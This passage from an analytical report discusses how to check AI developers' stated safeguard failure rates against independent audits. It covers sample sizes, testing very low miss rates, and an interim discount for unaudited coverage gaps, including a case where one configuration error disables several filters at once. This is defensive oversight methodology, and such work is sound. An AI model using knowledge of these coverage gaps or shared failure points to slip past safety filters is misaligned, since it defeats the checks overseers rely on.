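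The average error in developers' stated failure rates could be useful even if the audit scores turned out to be worthless. If developers typically understated their failure rates by half, analysts could double every stated rate without auditing anyone. An audit is worth its cost only if it helps identify which developers' figures need larger corrections.

Detecting a correlation of 0.5 with 80 per cent power takes about 29 independent pairs. Safety climate had weaker correlations with accidents in other industries, so 0.5 may be optimistic. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 would take about 85 pairs.

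Several releases from one developer don't provide independent pairs, because the same people may repeat the same mistakes. Suppose the log ratios for two releases from one developer have a correlation of 0.5, and each developer gets a single audit score. Five releases from each of six developers make 30 pairs, but these carry as much information as ten independent ones. The chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 between audit scores and log ratios is then about 30 per cent.

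More releases from the same six developers would help little, because all their releases together would never provide more information than 12 independent pairs. The study would need about 18 developers with five releases each. It may be hard to find that many developers that publish comparable rates and let outsiders test them.

Researchers could learn more from a few developers by auditing each safeguard separately. They might record whether a filter covers all products, whether someone tests it after every change, and who reviews the results. These answers can differ between two filters at the same company, so they could compare the filters while holding the company's general culture constant. Such a study would show whether these practices matter, but not how much to correct reliability estimates for a company's overall culture.

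Very low failure rates are also hard to verify. OpenAI reports a score of 99.99 per cent for Astra's resistance to users who try to override higher-priority instructions. At that rate, an independent tester would need about 100,000 attempts to see ten failures. If a test found no failures, the logarithm in the formula would be undefined. The researchers should therefore model the number of failures directly, as in the hierarchical model for leaks, with the developer's stated rate replacing the rate expected from a site's equipment.

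Small disagreements may come from the test itself. When Anthropic updated the software for a test of virology knowledge, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 while Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful. The researchers should have two teams measure some of the same safeguards to learn how much variation to expect.

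The developer should state its reliability estimate first, and the auditors should assign their score before anyone runs the independent test. Someone other than the developer should choose which safeguards to test, preferably at random, because a company might offer only those it trusts most. METR's planned test of OpenAI's monitors could provide one of the first pairs of stated and measured failure rates if OpenAI stated the rate it expected beforehand.

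### An interim discount

Until such a study exists, a regulator or customer could apply a one-sided discount. They would raise a developer's stated failure rate if nobody independent had checked the safeguard's coverage, but would never lower it, even after a good audit. For example, they could assume that every unaudited safeguard is off for 2 per cent of traffic. A stated miss rate of 1 per cent would then become about 3 per cent, and a stated rate of 0.01 per cent would become about 2 per cent.

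A rule that lets audits only raise the estimated failure rate is easier to justify for AI developers than for chemical plants, whose generic failure rates already include the effects of average management. A filter's failure rate in a controlled test is more like a design probability of failure on demand (PFD), and gaps in coverage can only make the actual rate higher.

The discount would also give developers a reason to let auditors count unfiltered requests, because doing so could remove the discount, while rewriting policies would not. And it would stop developers from gaining credit for ever smaller miss rates in tests when the coverage gap may matter far more. ONR similarly limits what licensees may claim for software without a sound justification.

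The 2 per cent figure is invented. The 2026 disclosures show that gaps exist, but they are as consistent with an average gap of 0.01 per cent as with one of 5 per cent. If most developers have very small gaps, the discount would make their stated figures less accurate, especially for the best filters.

Some published rates are also already too pessimistic. OpenAI's tests of difficult conversations probably overstate how often its products fail in ordinary use, because the company chose hard cases and left out some of its safeguards. Discounting those rates would make them less accurate. The rule would therefore have to distinguish rates meant to describe a deployed safeguard from scores meant only to compare models.

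The discount could also discourage disclosure. A developer that publishes a miss rate of 1 per cent would have it raised to 3 per cent, while one that only calls its risk "low" would have no number to adjust. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 summarises some results as "high harmless response rates". To avoid rewarding vagueness, a regulator would have to assume a poor rate for any important safeguard without a published figure.

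Finally, applying the discount separately to each safeguard could make the total discount much too small. Suppose three filters each independently miss 1 per cent of harmful requests. Applying the discount to each filter raises the calculated chance that a request gets past all three from one in a million to 26 in a million. But if one configuration error switches off all three for the same 2 per cent of traffic, the true chance is about 2 per cent, more than 700 times higher. Auditors should check whether the filters share a switch, a software update or a team, and if they do, apply the discount once to the whole set.
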